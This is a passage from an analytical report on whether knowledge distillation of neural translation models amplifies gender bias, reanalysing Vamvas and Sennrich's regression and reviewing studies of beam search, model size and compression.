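| Model | Parameters | German BLEU | German female accuracy | Russian BLEU | Russian female accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published teachers | 270 million | 41.4 | 60.1% | 31.9 | 39.6% |
| Students of published teachers | 270 million | 42.0 | 52.1% | 29.6 | 25.7% |
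| Students of published teachers | 51 million | 38.6 | 38.9% | 25.8 | 19.4% |
| Students of published teachers | 18 million | 34.7 | 0.5% | 24.9 | 14.2% |
| Teachers trained from scratch | 270 million | 37.3 | 29.5% | 26.4 | 19.8% |
| Students of from-scratch teachers | 270 million | 37.4 | 27.9% | 28.3 | 9.4% |
| Students of from-scratch teachers | 51 million | 35.7 | 21.5% | 25.5 | 11.0% |
| Students of from-scratch teachers | 18 million | 32.6 | 10.2% | 22.5 | 7.7% |
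| Baselines | 51 million | 34.0 | 15.1% | 24.6 | 10.1% |
| Baselines | 18 million | 29.8 | 1.7% | 21.2 | 8.7% |

Nearly all of these models, distilled or not, do badly on women. Female accuracy is below 50% for every Russian model, while male accuracy is between 79% and 98% for all 60 models. Almost all the errors are therefore towards the masculine.

### Models with equal BLEU

Vamvas and Sennrich based their conclusion on a comparison at equal BLEU. They used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant. Their model was

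female accuracy = a + b × BLEU + c × D

where D is 1 for a student and 0 for any other model. The number b is the expected gain in female accuracy for each additional point of BLEU, and c is the expected difference between a student and another model with the same BLEU. The constant a only sets the overall level. The estimates were:

| Language | b (per point of BLEU) | c (student) |
|---|---|---|
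| German | +5.00 | −7.56 |
| Russian | +2.52 | −5.21 |

A German student's female accuracy should be about 7.6 percentage points lower than that of another German model with the same BLEU. All four estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level.

Results on a second test set, MuCoW, support their reading. Its sentences contain words with several meanings, such as "starter", which can be a dish (*Vorspeise* in German) or part of an engine (*Anlasser*). Accuracy was always lower on the rarer meanings than on the more frequent ones. At equal BLEU, students scored 6.47 points lower on the rarer meanings for German and 2.14 points lower for Russian. Vamvas and Sennrich therefore describe the gender errors as overgeneralisation, in which a model uses a word's most common translation even where the context requires another.

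But the figure of 7.56 points is easy to misread. In a regression of this form, c equals the difference in average accuracy between students and other models, minus b times the difference in their average BLEU. For German, the averages over all 18 students and all 12 other models give

c = (25.18 − 26.63) − 5.00 × (36.84 − 35.62) = −1.45 − 6.10 = −7.55

which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The German students were on average only 1.45 points less accurate on women than the other models. The remaining 6.1 points are an improvement that their higher BLEU should have brought and didn't.

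For Russian, the two groups had almost the same average BLEU, so the adjustment hardly matters:

c = (14.58 − 19.56) − 2.52 × (26.09 − 26.03) = −4.98 − 0.15 = −5.13

This is close to the published −5.21, and here the students were indeed about five points worse than the comparison group. But that group includes the published teachers, which are by far the best Russian models in the experiment.

### Students and teachers of the same size

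Comparing the teachers trained from scratch with their 270-million-parameter students controls for size, architecture and the English sentences used in training. The models differ only in the target side of their training text, which is human translation for the teachers and machine translation for the students.

In Russian, the student translates better by BLEU (28.3 compared with 26.4), but its female accuracy is 9.4%, less than half the teacher's 19.8%. All three students had lower female accuracy than any of the three teachers, while their male accuracy rose from 85.6% to 91.2%. If the students had simply become worse at gender, their male accuracy would have fallen too, so they had shifted further towards masculine forms. Vamvas and Sennrich point to this combination of much better BLEU and more bias.

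The human annotators barely agreed on which Russian masculine nouns were errors, so it is hard to say how serious the drop is. Either way, the students would be using fewer feminine forms than their teachers.

The German results are much less striking. Female accuracy falls from 29.5% to 27.9%, but individual teachers range from 25.6% to 33.4% and individual students from 23.9% to 30.9%. Male accuracy also falls slightly, from 97.1% to 95.1%. With three runs of each, the German data are not good evidence that distillation at equal size made the model more biased.

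Female accuracy fell by a larger amount when the teachers were published models. German students of the same size as their teachers had a slightly higher BLEU, but female accuracy fell from 60.1% to 52.1%. In Russian it fell from 39.6% to 25.7%, and BLEU fell as well. Besides learning from different target text, these students missed their teachers' extra data and final training on competition-style text, which may explain part of the loss.

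### Same-size models trained on human translations

The baselines show how much of the small students' loss occurs without distillation:

| Language | Parameters | Baseline | Student of a from-scratch teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 51 million | 15.1% | 21.5% | +6.4 |
| German | 18 million | 1.7% | 10.2% | +8.4 |
| Russian | 51 million | 10.1% | 11.0% | +0.9 |
| Russian | 18 million | 8.7% | 7.7% | −1.0 |

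The small German students translated references to women more accurately than the baselines did, and the Russian students did so about as accurately as theirs. By this comparison, SeqKD did not amplify gender bias in small models in either language.

The German advantage is uncertain, though. The three 51-million-parameter students scored 26.4%, 26.8% and 11.4%, and the three baselines 21.0%, 14.8% and 9.6%, so the two groups overlap. Two of the 18-million-parameter students scored 17.4% and 12.2%, but the third scored 0.9%, no better than the baselines. More runs could shrink or remove the advantage. The data do rule out a large loss for German students of this kind, at least on this test.

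This result is compatible with the regression. The 18-million-parameter German student has a BLEU of 32.6, which is 2.8 points higher than its baseline's 29.8. At 5.00 points of female accuracy per point of BLEU, the student should be 14 points more accurate on women than the baseline, but it is only 8.4 points more accurate. It therefore counts as more biased than expected for its BLEU, even though it makes fewer errors about women than the baseline it would replace.

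With the published teachers, students did better still, except for the smallest German student. The Russian students beat the same-size baselines at both small sizes, by 9.3 and 5.5 points. In German, the 51-million-parameter students reached 38.9%, compared with 15.1% for the baselines and 29.5% for the 270-million-parameter models trained from scratch. So a student with a good teacher can translate references to women more accurately than a model five times its size trained on human translations.

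### The fall with size

As the German students of the published teachers get smaller, female accuracy drops from 52.1% to 38.9% and then to 0.5%, while BLEU falls much less sharply, from 42.0 to 38.6 and 34.7. All three of the smallest students scored 0.6% or lower, so one unlucky run does not explain the collapse. These models translate almost every woman as a man, yet their BLEU is higher than that of the 51-million-parameter baselines, which get 15.1% of the women right.

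Accuracy for men rises from 92.2% to 97.1% over the same range. The smallest students' overall accuracy is therefore still about 49%, which hides the collapse in accuracy for women.

Female accuracy also falls with size in the baselines, which learned from human translations. In German, it is 29.5% at 270 million parameters, 15.1% at 51 million and 1.7% at 18 million. It falls less in the students of the from-scratch teachers, from 27.9% to 21.5% to 10.2% at the same sizes. A steep drop therefore doesn't prove that the teacher's text caused it. The drop also varies by language and teacher. The Russian students of the published teachers go from 25.7% to 19.4% to 14.2%, without collapsing at the smallest size.

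A better teacher also does not guarantee a less biased student. Among German models with 18 million parameters, students of the published teachers have a higher BLEU than students of the teachers trained from scratch (34.7 compared with 32.6), but a much lower female accuracy (0.5% compared with 10.2%).

### How much the regression can bear

The regression is the paper's strongest evidence for amplified bias in German, where the direct comparisons show little or no amplification, but it has several weaknesses.

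One problem is that the regression counts the published teachers as ordinary undistilled models. They had extra data and extra training, and their female accuracy is high even for their BLEU. No small undistilled model in the experiment had these advantages, so the regression can't distinguish the effect of learning from a teacher's translations from the effect of lacking the published teachers' training.

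Leaving out the published teachers and their students gives a cleaner comparison, with nine students and nine other models per language that all go back to the same human translations. Rerunning the regression on these models, using the scores in the appendix, changes the German result considerably:

| Language | Student effect, all 30 models | Student effect, 18 from-scratch models | Standard error of the latter |
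|---|---|---|---|
| German | −7.56 | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Russian | −5.21 | −4.9 | 1.9 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, and an effect smaller than about twice its standard error is not statistically significant. The German effect nearly disappears. The Russian effect remains, but most of it comes from the largest students, whose female accuracy was 10.5 points below their teachers'. At the two smaller sizes, Russian students and baselines differed by a point or less.

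An ordinary regression also treats the 30 models as independent, but three students learn from each teacher's translations, and the three runs of each kind have almost the same BLEU. In effect, there are ten kinds of model with three runs each. A more cautious regression on the ten averages gives similar effects, −7.7 for German and −5.2 for Russian, but the standard errors are about 4.5 and 3.7, so neither effect is statistically significant.

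The regression also assumes that female accuracy changes by the same amount with each point of BLEU, but accuracy can't fall below zero, and several of the smallest models are already there. The German result depends heavily on the three smallest students of the published teachers, which have near-zero female accuracy despite fairly good BLEU. Without those three models, the student effect shrinks from −7.56 to −4.3 and is no longer significant. The collapse in those models is real, but it is evidence only about very small students of strong teachers.

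Finally, BLEU is an imperfect way to match models. Of the three published German teachers, the one with the highest BLEU, 42.7, had a female accuracy of 50.3%, while the one with the lowest, 40.6, reached 66.3%. The Russian teachers show the same pattern, with smaller differences. Two models with equal BLEU may therefore differ in female accuracy for reasons unrelated to distillation.

The conclusion may still be right. The effect has the same direction in both languages, on the MuCoW test, and in every version of the regression above. But its size for German depends on which models the calculation includes, and the evidence that SeqKD itself caused the effect is weak.

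### Choosing a model

The experiment supports a different claim about amplification for each baseline:

| Comparison | German | Russian | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of equal BLEU | 7.56 points lower | 5.21 points lower | Students do worse on women than their BLEU suggests, though the size of the effect is uncertain |
| From-scratch teacher, same size | 1.7 points lower | 10.5 points lower | SeqKD made a large model more biased in Russian, with no clear effect in German |
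| Baseline, 51 million parameters | 6.4 points higher | 0.9 points higher | SeqKD did not make these small models more biased |
| Baseline, 18 million parameters | 8.4 points higher | 1.0 point lower | The same, with large variation between runs in German |

For most people who deploy a distilled model, the same-size comparison matters most, because they need a small model and can't use the large teacher. Their alternative to distillation is to train a small model on human translations, which in this experiment gave about the same female accuracy as distillation in Russian and probably lower female accuracy in German.

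The comparison with the teacher matters to a company that wants to save money by replacing its large model with a smaller one. Its users would be affected by the whole change, whether the model's size or its training text causes women's job titles to come out in the masculine. Replacing a published German teacher with its 51-million-parameter student would lower female accuracy from 60.1% to 38.9%, and using the 18-million-parameter student would lower it to almost zero.

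The equal-BLEU comparison matters mainly for how developers choose between models. The German students show that when SeqKD raises BLEU by two or three points, gender accuracy can lag behind or even collapse, so a developer who looks only at BLEU may overestimate it. Measuring female accuracy directly for each candidate avoids this mistake and requires only a test set and an evaluator.

### Attempts at replication

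The closest thing to a replication covers different languages and only one of these comparisons. Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Mode*, distilled NLLB-200, a model from Meta that translates between 200 languages. The teacher had 1.3 billion parameters and the students 65 million, about 5% as many. The researchers tested translation from English into Swahili, Igbo and Bambara with WinoMT and contrastive conditioning. These are the scores for the teacher and for students that learned from a single beam search translation of each sentence:

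| Target language | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| Igbo | 52.7% | 49.4% |
| Bambara | 58.3% | 50.8% |

The students score lower in all three languages, which fits the idea that distilled models are more biased than their teachers. But the students are about twenty times smaller, and the study has no model of the students' size trained on human translations, so it can't show whether distillation or size caused the difference. The scores also combine men and women, so they don't show whether the students favoured masculine forms.

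The choice of languages is a bigger problem. Swahili, Igbo and Bambara have no masculine and feminine noun classes, and each uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". A correct translation of "the doctor" will often fit a man and a woman equally well, which leaves the test little to detect. Even an unbiased model would then be expected to score close to 50%. The teacher also served as the evaluator, which may have favoured its own translations over the students'. *Beyond the Mode* is thus weak evidence on whether SeqKD amplifies gender bias. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports the same scores from the same experiments, so it adds no independent evidence.

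Two other studies found more gender bias in related settings. *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?* (2022) reports that compressing translation models amplified gender bias even in languages with plenty of training data, while average BLEU fell only slightly. However, it examines ways of shrinking an existing model rather than training on a teacher's translations. In *On Knowledge Distillation for Direct Speech Translation* (2020), a distilled speech translation model was more biased about the speaker's gender than an undistilled one, but its teacher received only the text, not the speaker's voice.

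The best template for a proper replication is Dankers and Raunak's study of memorisation. It compared teachers, students and same-size baselines trained on human translations, in five language directions. SeqKD gave the students better quality scores than the baselines but also more of certain faults. For example, the students got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often on average, although this varied a lot and one direction showed no increase. Nobody appears to have published a gender test with this design since 2021.

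Later papers often cite Vamvas and Sennrich for more than their experiment tested. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues cite them for the claim that distilled models are more biased than their teachers. Vamvas and Sennrich's appendix clearly supports this for Russian but not for German models trained from scratch. A survey by De Gibert and colleagues cites them for the claim that distilled models rely too much on gender stereotypes when they translate occupations. The experiment measured accuracy for women across all occupations, without separating stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones, so it shows a masculine default but not whether distillation strengthens stereotypes. The survey also concludes that researchers have not explored the fairness of distilled translation models enough.

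## First explanation: the teacher's search discards rarer gendered forms

The first explanation is that bias grows when the teacher generates the synthetic corpus. Beam search usually picks the more common gender, so the rarer forms appear in the corpus less often than the teacher's probabilities would predict.

Vanmassenhove (2019) proposed in *Lost in Translation* that a preference for dominant forms might cause both the poorer vocabulary of machine translation and its exaggerated gender bias. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues apply this general idea to distillation. They argue that beam search may make stereotyped translations more frequent in the synthetic corpus, which would explain why students are more biased than their teachers.

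### How 70% becomes 100%

Suppose that 1,000 English sentences each mention a doctor of unknown gender, and that for each one the teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to a translation with "Arzt" and 0.3 to an otherwise identical translation with "Ärztin". If the teacher samples translations according to these probabilities, the synthetic corpus will contain about 700 masculine forms and 300 feminine ones. If it instead takes the mode, which is the most probable translation, all 1,000 forms will be masculine.

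Let f be the share of feminine forms in the corpus and p the probability that the student gives to "Ärztin". Nothing in these sentences indicates which doctors should be women, so the student can do no better than use the same p for all of them. Its average loss is

loss = − f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = f. After training on the sampled corpus, the ideal student gives "Ärztin" 0.3, just as the teacher did. In the mode corpus f is zero, so the loss is −log(1 − p), and this reaches its minimum only when the student never writes "Ärztin". A student that kept the teacher's 0.3 would have a loss of 0.36 on every sentence (using natural logarithms), and further training would push the 0.3 towards zero.

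*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou, Gu and Neubig, 2019) describes taking the mode as the extreme case of lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. In the example, a temperature of τ raises both probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. The split stays at 70 to 30 at τ = 1, becomes 84 to 16 at τ = 0.5 and 97 to 3 at τ = 0.25, and approaches 100 to 0 as τ approaches zero.

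### When taking the mode should help

The same rule also sharpens correct choices. If "her" in the source lifts "Ärztin" to 0.8, a sampled corpus will have the wrong gender in about 200 of 1,000 sentences, while the mode is right in all of them. With only two forms to choose from, the result depends on which one has more than half of the probability:

| Cue in the source | Teacher's probability for "Ärztin" | "Ärztin" per 1,000, sampling | "Ärztin" per 1,000, mode | Effect of taking the mode |
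|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 300 | 0 | The feminine form disappears |
| "her", with a strong effect on the teacher | 0.8 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 errors disappear |
| "her", with a weak effect on the teacher | 0.4 | 400 | 0 | 600 errors become 1,000 |
| "his" | 0.05 | 50 | 0 | 50 errors disappear |

SeqKD should therefore improve gender accuracy for men in most occupations, and for women wherever the teacher already gives the feminine form a probability above one half. It should reduce accuracy most for women in stereotypically male occupations, where a pronoun may make the feminine form more likely but still leave its probability below one half.

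In real models, the correct gender can be in the minority or the majority. In the samples that Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew for the mechanic referred to as "she", feminine nouns made up 34% of the Spanish translations but 56% of the Ukrainian ones. If the most likely translation has the majority gender, always choosing it would eliminate the correct form in Spanish and produce it every time in Ukrainian.

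The mode doesn't always have the majority gender, though, because it is the single most likely sentence. If the masculine translations are spread over many wordings and there is only one feminine wording, the mode may be feminine even though most of the probability is masculine.

The arithmetic explains why a student would be more biased than the human translations, but not why it would be more biased than its teacher. The teacher normally uses beam search for its users too, so it already outputs "Arzt" for all 1,000 ambiguous sentences. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would do the same, and so would a same-size model trained on human translations with a 70 to 30 split, if it also used beam search.

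Training on the teacher's mode changes the student's own beam search output only if the student also confuses sentences that the teacher can tell apart. Suppose that 400 sentences have a feminine cue and the teacher gives "Ärztin" a probability of 0.95, while the other 600 have no cue and the probability is 0.3. Sampling would yield about 380 + 180 = 560 feminine forms, and taking the mode would yield 400. A student that couldn't pick up the cue would learn only the overall share of feminine forms, which is 56% in the sampled corpus and 40% in the mode corpus. With beam search, it would write "Ärztin" everywhere if trained on the sampled corpus and "Arzt" everywhere if trained on the mode corpus.

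### Occupation nouns in a real synthetic corpus

Vamvas and Sennrich looked for this kind of shift in the English–German corpus they used for training. For each English occupation, they listed three or four common masculine German nouns and about as many feminine ones, then searched the German text for every inflected form. They left out nouns whose form doesn't reliably show the person's gender, such as *Angestellte* ("employee").

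A sentence pair counted as masculine if the English side contained the occupation and the German side contained one of the masculine forms, and the same rule applied to feminine forms. Pairs with no listed form, or with both a masculine and a feminine one, went into a third group. The researchers compared the human translations with the translations of the same English sentences by three teachers and by three students of the same size:

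| German text | Masculine | Feminine | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 39.4% | 3.6% | 57.0% |
| Teachers' translations | 44.5% | 3.4% | 52.1% |
| Students' translations | 45.2% | 3.3% | 51.5% |

Masculine forms gain 5.1 points when the teachers translate the corpus and only 0.7 points more when the students do. Most of the increase therefore occurs before any student is trained, as the explanation predicts. The students were as large as their teachers, so lower capacity can't explain the rest.

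However, only 0.2 of the 5.1 points came from feminine forms. The other 4.9 came from the third group, which holds neutral and impersonal wordings, rare nouns and anything else the lists didn't cover. The counts don't show whether the teacher changed the gender or only the word. The masculine count would rise if a human translator used a rare masculine word for "driver" and the teacher used the common *Fahrer*, even though the gender stayed the same. It would also rise if the human wrote "Ärztinnen und Ärzte" (women and men doctors) and the teacher wrote only "Ärzte", leaving out the explicit mention of women.

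One way around this is to look only at the forms the search identified. Among these, the feminine share falls from 8.4% in the human translations to 7.1% in the teachers' and 6.8% in the students'. The decline is real but much smaller than the rise in masculine forms suggests.

The effect is stronger for individual words. For "doctor", the results were:

| German text | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
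| Human translations | 77.8% | 2.0% |
| Teachers' translations | 83.5% | 1.4% |
| Students' translations | 85.1% | 1.1% |

The feminine share falls by almost half over the two steps. In the worked example it fell to zero at once, because all 1,000 sentences were ambiguous in the same way. In a real corpus, many feminine forms probably survive because something in the English sentence makes them the most likely translation.

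Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, report a larger loss for the feminine French word *présidente*. They trained several systems on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament and had each one translate the English side of its own training data, as a SeqKD teacher does. The human translations contained *présidente* 1,490 times. A Transformer, the type of neural network that most current translation models use, wrote it only 617 times. The count for the masculine *président* fell only slightly, from 93,774 to 92,946.

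An older type of neural network wrote *présidente* 291 times, and a pre-neural statistical system wrote it 496 times. The researchers didn't train students on any of this text, but a student trained on the Transformer's output would have had fewer than half as many examples of the feminine form as a model trained on the human translations.

### Sampling compared with beam search

These counts show that machine translation loses feminine forms, but they don't show that the search causes the loss. A model's probabilities may already be more skewed towards masculine forms than its training data, in which case sampling would lose feminine forms too. To separate the two causes, researchers have to compare decoding methods.

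Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, did this for translation from German to English, using data from the 2017 WMT competition. They measured recall, which is the share of the pronouns in the human translations that the system also produced. On the test set, the results for female pronouns were:

| Pronoun | Sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
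| she | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| her | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Recall for male pronouns was higher with beam search than with sampling. Beam search also replaced "she" and "her" with male pronouns more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

The two columns come from models with very different amounts of training, though. Roberts and colleagues wanted to compare systems with the same BLEU, but beam search gave the fully trained model about 14 points more than sampling did. They therefore used beam search on a model that had seen only a third of the training data, once. Its BLEU was 16.2, the same as the fully trained model's with sampling. The less trained model may have learned little more than which pronouns are common, so the table probably overstates the effect of beam search.

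Their results for fully trained models are better evidence. In translation from German or French into English, male pronouns were more common in the training data, and beam search increased their share further. From English into German, beam search favoured *sie* over *er* ("he"). *Sie* is the more frequent word because it can mean "they" or "you" as well as "she". Beam search thus favoured the more common pronoun, whether it was masculine or feminine. This fits the explanation well, although many uses of *sie* do not mean "she".

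Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, left the model unchanged and examined the translations that beam search normally throws away. They translated the WinoMT sentences and kept up to 20 candidates for each. They then picked the candidate whose occupation noun had the correct gender, and used the model's probabilities only to break ties. The table shows gender accuracy:

| Target language | Likeliest of 4 candidates | Likeliest of 20 candidates | Best gender match among 20 |
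|---|---|---|---|
| German | 60.1% | 59.0% | 74.3% |
| Spanish | 47.8% | 46.4% | 63.5% |
| Hebrew | 47.5% | 46.8% | 59.3% |

For German, the model ranked a candidate with the correct gender below one with the wrong gender in about 15% of sentences. SeqKD would have put the incorrect translation into the synthetic corpus. With a wider beam, accuracy fell slightly in all three languages. The model gave these incorrect translations a higher probability, so searching more thoroughly for the most probable translation couldn't avoid them.

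One of the paper's examples is a news sentence about a politician called Calderon, "who had led polls before election day". The German translation with the masculine *der* for "who" had a log probability of −12.3, and the one with the feminine *die* had −14.6. If these are natural logarithms, the masculine version was about ten times as likely. Earlier sentences in the article showed that the feminine was correct, but the model's input was this sentence alone. Beam search returns the masculine version, so the student isn't trained on the feminine one.

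Choosing translations by a different rule may not remove the bias. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) sampled 50 translations of each sentence and used automatic quality metrics to choose the best. This improved overall quality for both genders compared with greedy decoding, but its effect on the gap between them depended on the metric.

### The loss of variety in distilled text

Beam search also removes variety that has nothing to do with gender. Zhou and colleagues measured this with a complexity score, the average entropy of the translations of each source word, which is higher for more varied text. One English–German teacher produced four synthetic corpora, each with a different decoding method, and the researchers trained a student on each:

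| Teacher's decoding method | Complexity of the corpus | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 3.62 | 6.6 |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest tokens | 2.41 | 14.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.90 | 19.5 |

Beam search produced the least varied corpus and the best student, which helps explain why developers use it. These students predicted all the words of a sentence at once. Models of this type have particular trouble with varied training text, so the differences in BLEU may be smaller for ordinary students.

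More variety also didn't make the sampled corpus more like human translation. Zhou and colleagues used a second score to measure how far each corpus's word choices depart from those in the human text, with lower scores meaning a closer match. The sampled corpus scored 3.35 and the beam search corpus 2.95. Sampling brings in unsuitable words along with rare but legitimate ones.

Another of their experiments shows why a teacher's text is so regular. They paired English sentences with translations into German, French and Spanish, and trained a teacher without telling it which language to use. The complexity of the full data was 3.67. Keeping one translation per sentence at random lowered it to 3.30, while replacing all three with the teacher's own translation lowered it to 2.64. Both methods leave one translation per sentence, but the teacher chose the language more systematically than random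 selection did. The same could happen with gendered forms. Human translators may make different choices for similar sentences, while a teacher that picks the most probable translation tends to repeat its choice.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues found less variety in machine translations than in the training data on all nine of their measures. For example, the 1,000 most frequent words made up 79.8% of the human French text and 82.0% of the Transformer's. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues report that word frequencies were closer to those of ordinary text when a teacher sampled ten translations of each sentence than when it used beam search to translate each sentence in a larger set once.

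Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024), in *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, found a similar loss of grammatical variety and attributed it to beam search. They compared human translations from English into French, German and Chinese with model translations produced by beam search or sampling. The sampled translations were at least as grammatically varied as the human ones, while the beam search translations were less varied and favoured constructions that mirror the English sentence.

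This preference was strongest where the mirroring construction made up about half of the human translations. The worked example also implies large changes there, because a form with 51% of the probability ends up with all of it. By the same reasoning, a form with less than half should become rarer, but beam search usually made mirroring constructions more frequent even when they were in the minority. Luo and colleagues therefore regard the preference as a separate bias from the usual amplification of frequent patterns.

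The preference for mirroring shouldn't affect the choice between "Arzt" and "Ärztin", since both translate "doctor" with a single noun. It could make neutral paraphrases such as "ärztliche Fachperson" less likely, since they replace one noun with an adjective and a noun. This may be one reason the third group in Vamvas and Sennrich's counts shrank, but they didn't count neutral wordings separately.

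### Missing cues and missing forms

The main objection to the corpus counts is that they don't record whether the English sentence indicated the person's gender, so the extra masculine forms in the teachers' text could in principle all be acceptable translations.

Vamvas and Sennrich acknowledge this limitation. They used the counts only to motivate their WinoMT tests, which have a clear cue in every sentence. Those tests show that students make real errors, but not that the teacher's search caused them. The reranking experiment by Saunders and colleagues answers the objection better. They also used sentences with a clear cue, and found correct forms that the model had produced but that beam search would have discarded.

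Even acceptable masculine translations could do harm in a synthetic corpus. If the teacher translates "doctor" as "Arzt" in every ambiguous sentence, the student trains on fewer examples of "Ärztin" and may then use it less reliably when the source refers to a female doctor. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

A more serious problem for this explanation is that the search can only discard forms to which the teacher gives some probability. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues sampled translations of the mechanic sentence, the version with "they" produced only masculine nouns in all four target languages, and in Russian even the version with "she" produced no feminine noun. The feminine forms may still have had a small probability, because the sampling method skips very unlikely words. But for sentences like these, a sampled corpus would contain almost the same masculine forms as one made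 with beam search, and the bias would come from the teacher's probabilities.

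## Second explanation: small students fall back on the commonest form

Another explanation is that the student may be too small to connect an occupation with a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence, so it uses whichever gendered form it has seen most often. Distillation could make this worse, because the most common form is even more common in the teacher's translations than in human ones.

### Why ignoring the pronoun costs little

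To translate "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" into German correctly, a model has to distinguish the doctor from the nurse, work out that "her" refers to the doctor, and use this to choose the gender of the noun near the start of the German sentence. A model that always writes the masculine "der Arzt" can skip these steps.

Training gives a model little reason to learn the connection. In the English–German corpus that Vamvas and Sennrich searched, 8.4% of the gendered occupation nouns they identified in the human translations were feminine. A student that ignored every cue would do best to give the feminine form that probability each time. Its average loss on the choice of gender (using natural logarithms) would be

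− 0.084 log 0.084 − 0.916 log 0.916 ≈ 0.29

A student that always gave the right gender a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, so using the cues can lower the loss by at most 0.29 per occupation noun. If one sentence in 50 contains such a noun, the average reduction is about 0.006 per sentence. Making a single word in every sentence 1% more likely would lower the loss by 0.01 per sentence. A small model can therefore lower its loss more by using its few parameters for common words than for gender cues.

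The student that ignores cues still gives the feminine form a probability of 8.4%, but beam search will nearly always pick the masculine form. Its accuracy would therefore be close to 100% for men and close to zero for women.

In the teachers' translations of the same corpus, the feminine share was 7.1%, so the most a student can gain from learning the cues falls by about a tenth, to 0.26. But the teachers' text might also help the student. Kim and Rush argued that SeqKD lets a small model concentrate its parameters on a narrower range of translations, which could leave more parameters for the pronoun. That would fit Vamvas and Sennrich's small German students, which did somewhat better on sentences about women than same-size models trained on human translations.

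### Small models and shortcuts

Researchers who make the capacity argument often cite *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020), which studied a task that involves neither translation nor gender. A model predicts whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. In the training data, a second sentence that shares many words with the first usually follows from it, so a model can often answer correctly by counting shared words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".

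The researchers trained a model with 110 million parameters and one with 4 million on the same data. On test pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, the large model scored 98.1% and the small one 99.8%. On pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the large model scored 26.7% and the small one 0.4%. In Vamvas and Sennrich's work, the smallest students of the published German teachers had almost the same scores, with 97.1% for men and 0.5% for women.

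Neither model in this comparison learned the task from a teacher, so low capacity can produce this profile without distillation. The large model also failed on most of the difficult pairs, so extra capacity weakened the shortcut but did not remove it.

*What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?* tests the idea on translation by taking capacity away from a finished model. The model, M2M-100, has 12 billion parameters and translates between 100 languages. The researchers pruned it by setting 30% or 45% of its parameters to zero. Separately, they quantized it, which means storing every number with 8 bits instead of 32. They measured bias on WinoMT in ten languages with the score

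ψ = (F1 for men − F1 for women) / (F1 for men + F1 for women)

which is zero for a model that treats both equally and 100% for one that gets only men right.

| Version of M2M-100 | Memory | Average BLEU | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 22.4 | 17.4% |
| 30% pruned | 70% | 21.0 | 21.7% |
| 45% pruned | 55% | 15.1 | 29.0% |
| Quantized | 25% | 22.3 | 18.2% |

Removing parameters increased the bias, while storing them less precisely hardly affected it. For French and German, pruning 30% of the parameters made the model much more biased although BLEU stayed almost the same. The results from pruning 45% are less informative because that model had lost a third of its BLEU. Pruning probably overstates the harm of being small, because the pruned models weren't retrained, whereas a student that is small from the start can learn to use the parameters it has.

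### Speeding up a translator

Renduchintala and colleagues trained ordinary translation models on human translations, so they didn't study distillation either. They made the models faster in several ways and tested them on SimpleGEN, whose short sentences state the person's gender outright. Because developers usually combine such speed-ups, the researchers also tested them together. The table shows the English–German results as they added each change to the previous ones. The encoder is the part of the model that reads the source, and the decoder writes the translation.

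| Change | BLEU | Women in stereotypically male jobs | Men in the same jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 31.6% | 74.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 26.7 | 29.7% | 73.5% |
| Simplified attention in the decoder | 26.3 | 22.1% | 74.4% |
| Decoder cut from 6 layers to 2, encoder extended from 6 to 10 | 25.8 | 22.2% | 73.0% |
| Encoder back to 6 layers | 25.7 | 19.9% | 71.6% |
| Quantization | 24.7 | 14.8% | 70.3% |

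The full stack made translation about five times as fast. It lowered BLEU by 9.2% in relative terms, but accuracy on women in stereotypically male jobs fell by 53.2%. Accuracy on men in the same jobs fell by only 5.3%, so the faster model could still translate most of the occupations it had before, but it had become worse at using their feminine forms.

A masculine default doesn't explain all of the results. Accuracy on men in stereotypically female jobs also fell, from 52.3% to 36.7%. In English–Spanish, accuracy on women in stereotypically male jobs fell less, from 41.7% to 29.5%.

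These results are strong evidence that reducing the computation a translator needs can harm gender accuracy far more than BLEU, but weaker evidence that size is the reason. Of the 16.8 points lost for women in German, 7.6 came with the simplified attention, which replaces the decoder's learned weighting of the words already generated with a fixed average. Another 5.1 came with quantization, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged. The two changes to the number of layers together account for only 2.2 points, although adding the changes in another order might divide the loss differently.

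The researchers also applied each change alone. Cutting the decoder to two layers while keeping six in the encoder lowered accuracy on women in male jobs by 1.3 points in German and 7.9 in Spanish. Greedy decoding did the least harm overall. On all sentences that contradict the stereotype, it lowered accuracy from 39.7% to 39.2% in German and raised it from 44.2% to 44.9% in Spanish. This result is consistent with the first explanation, because greedy decoding also favours the most likely words and so doesn't test the effect of sampling.

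### DistilBERT

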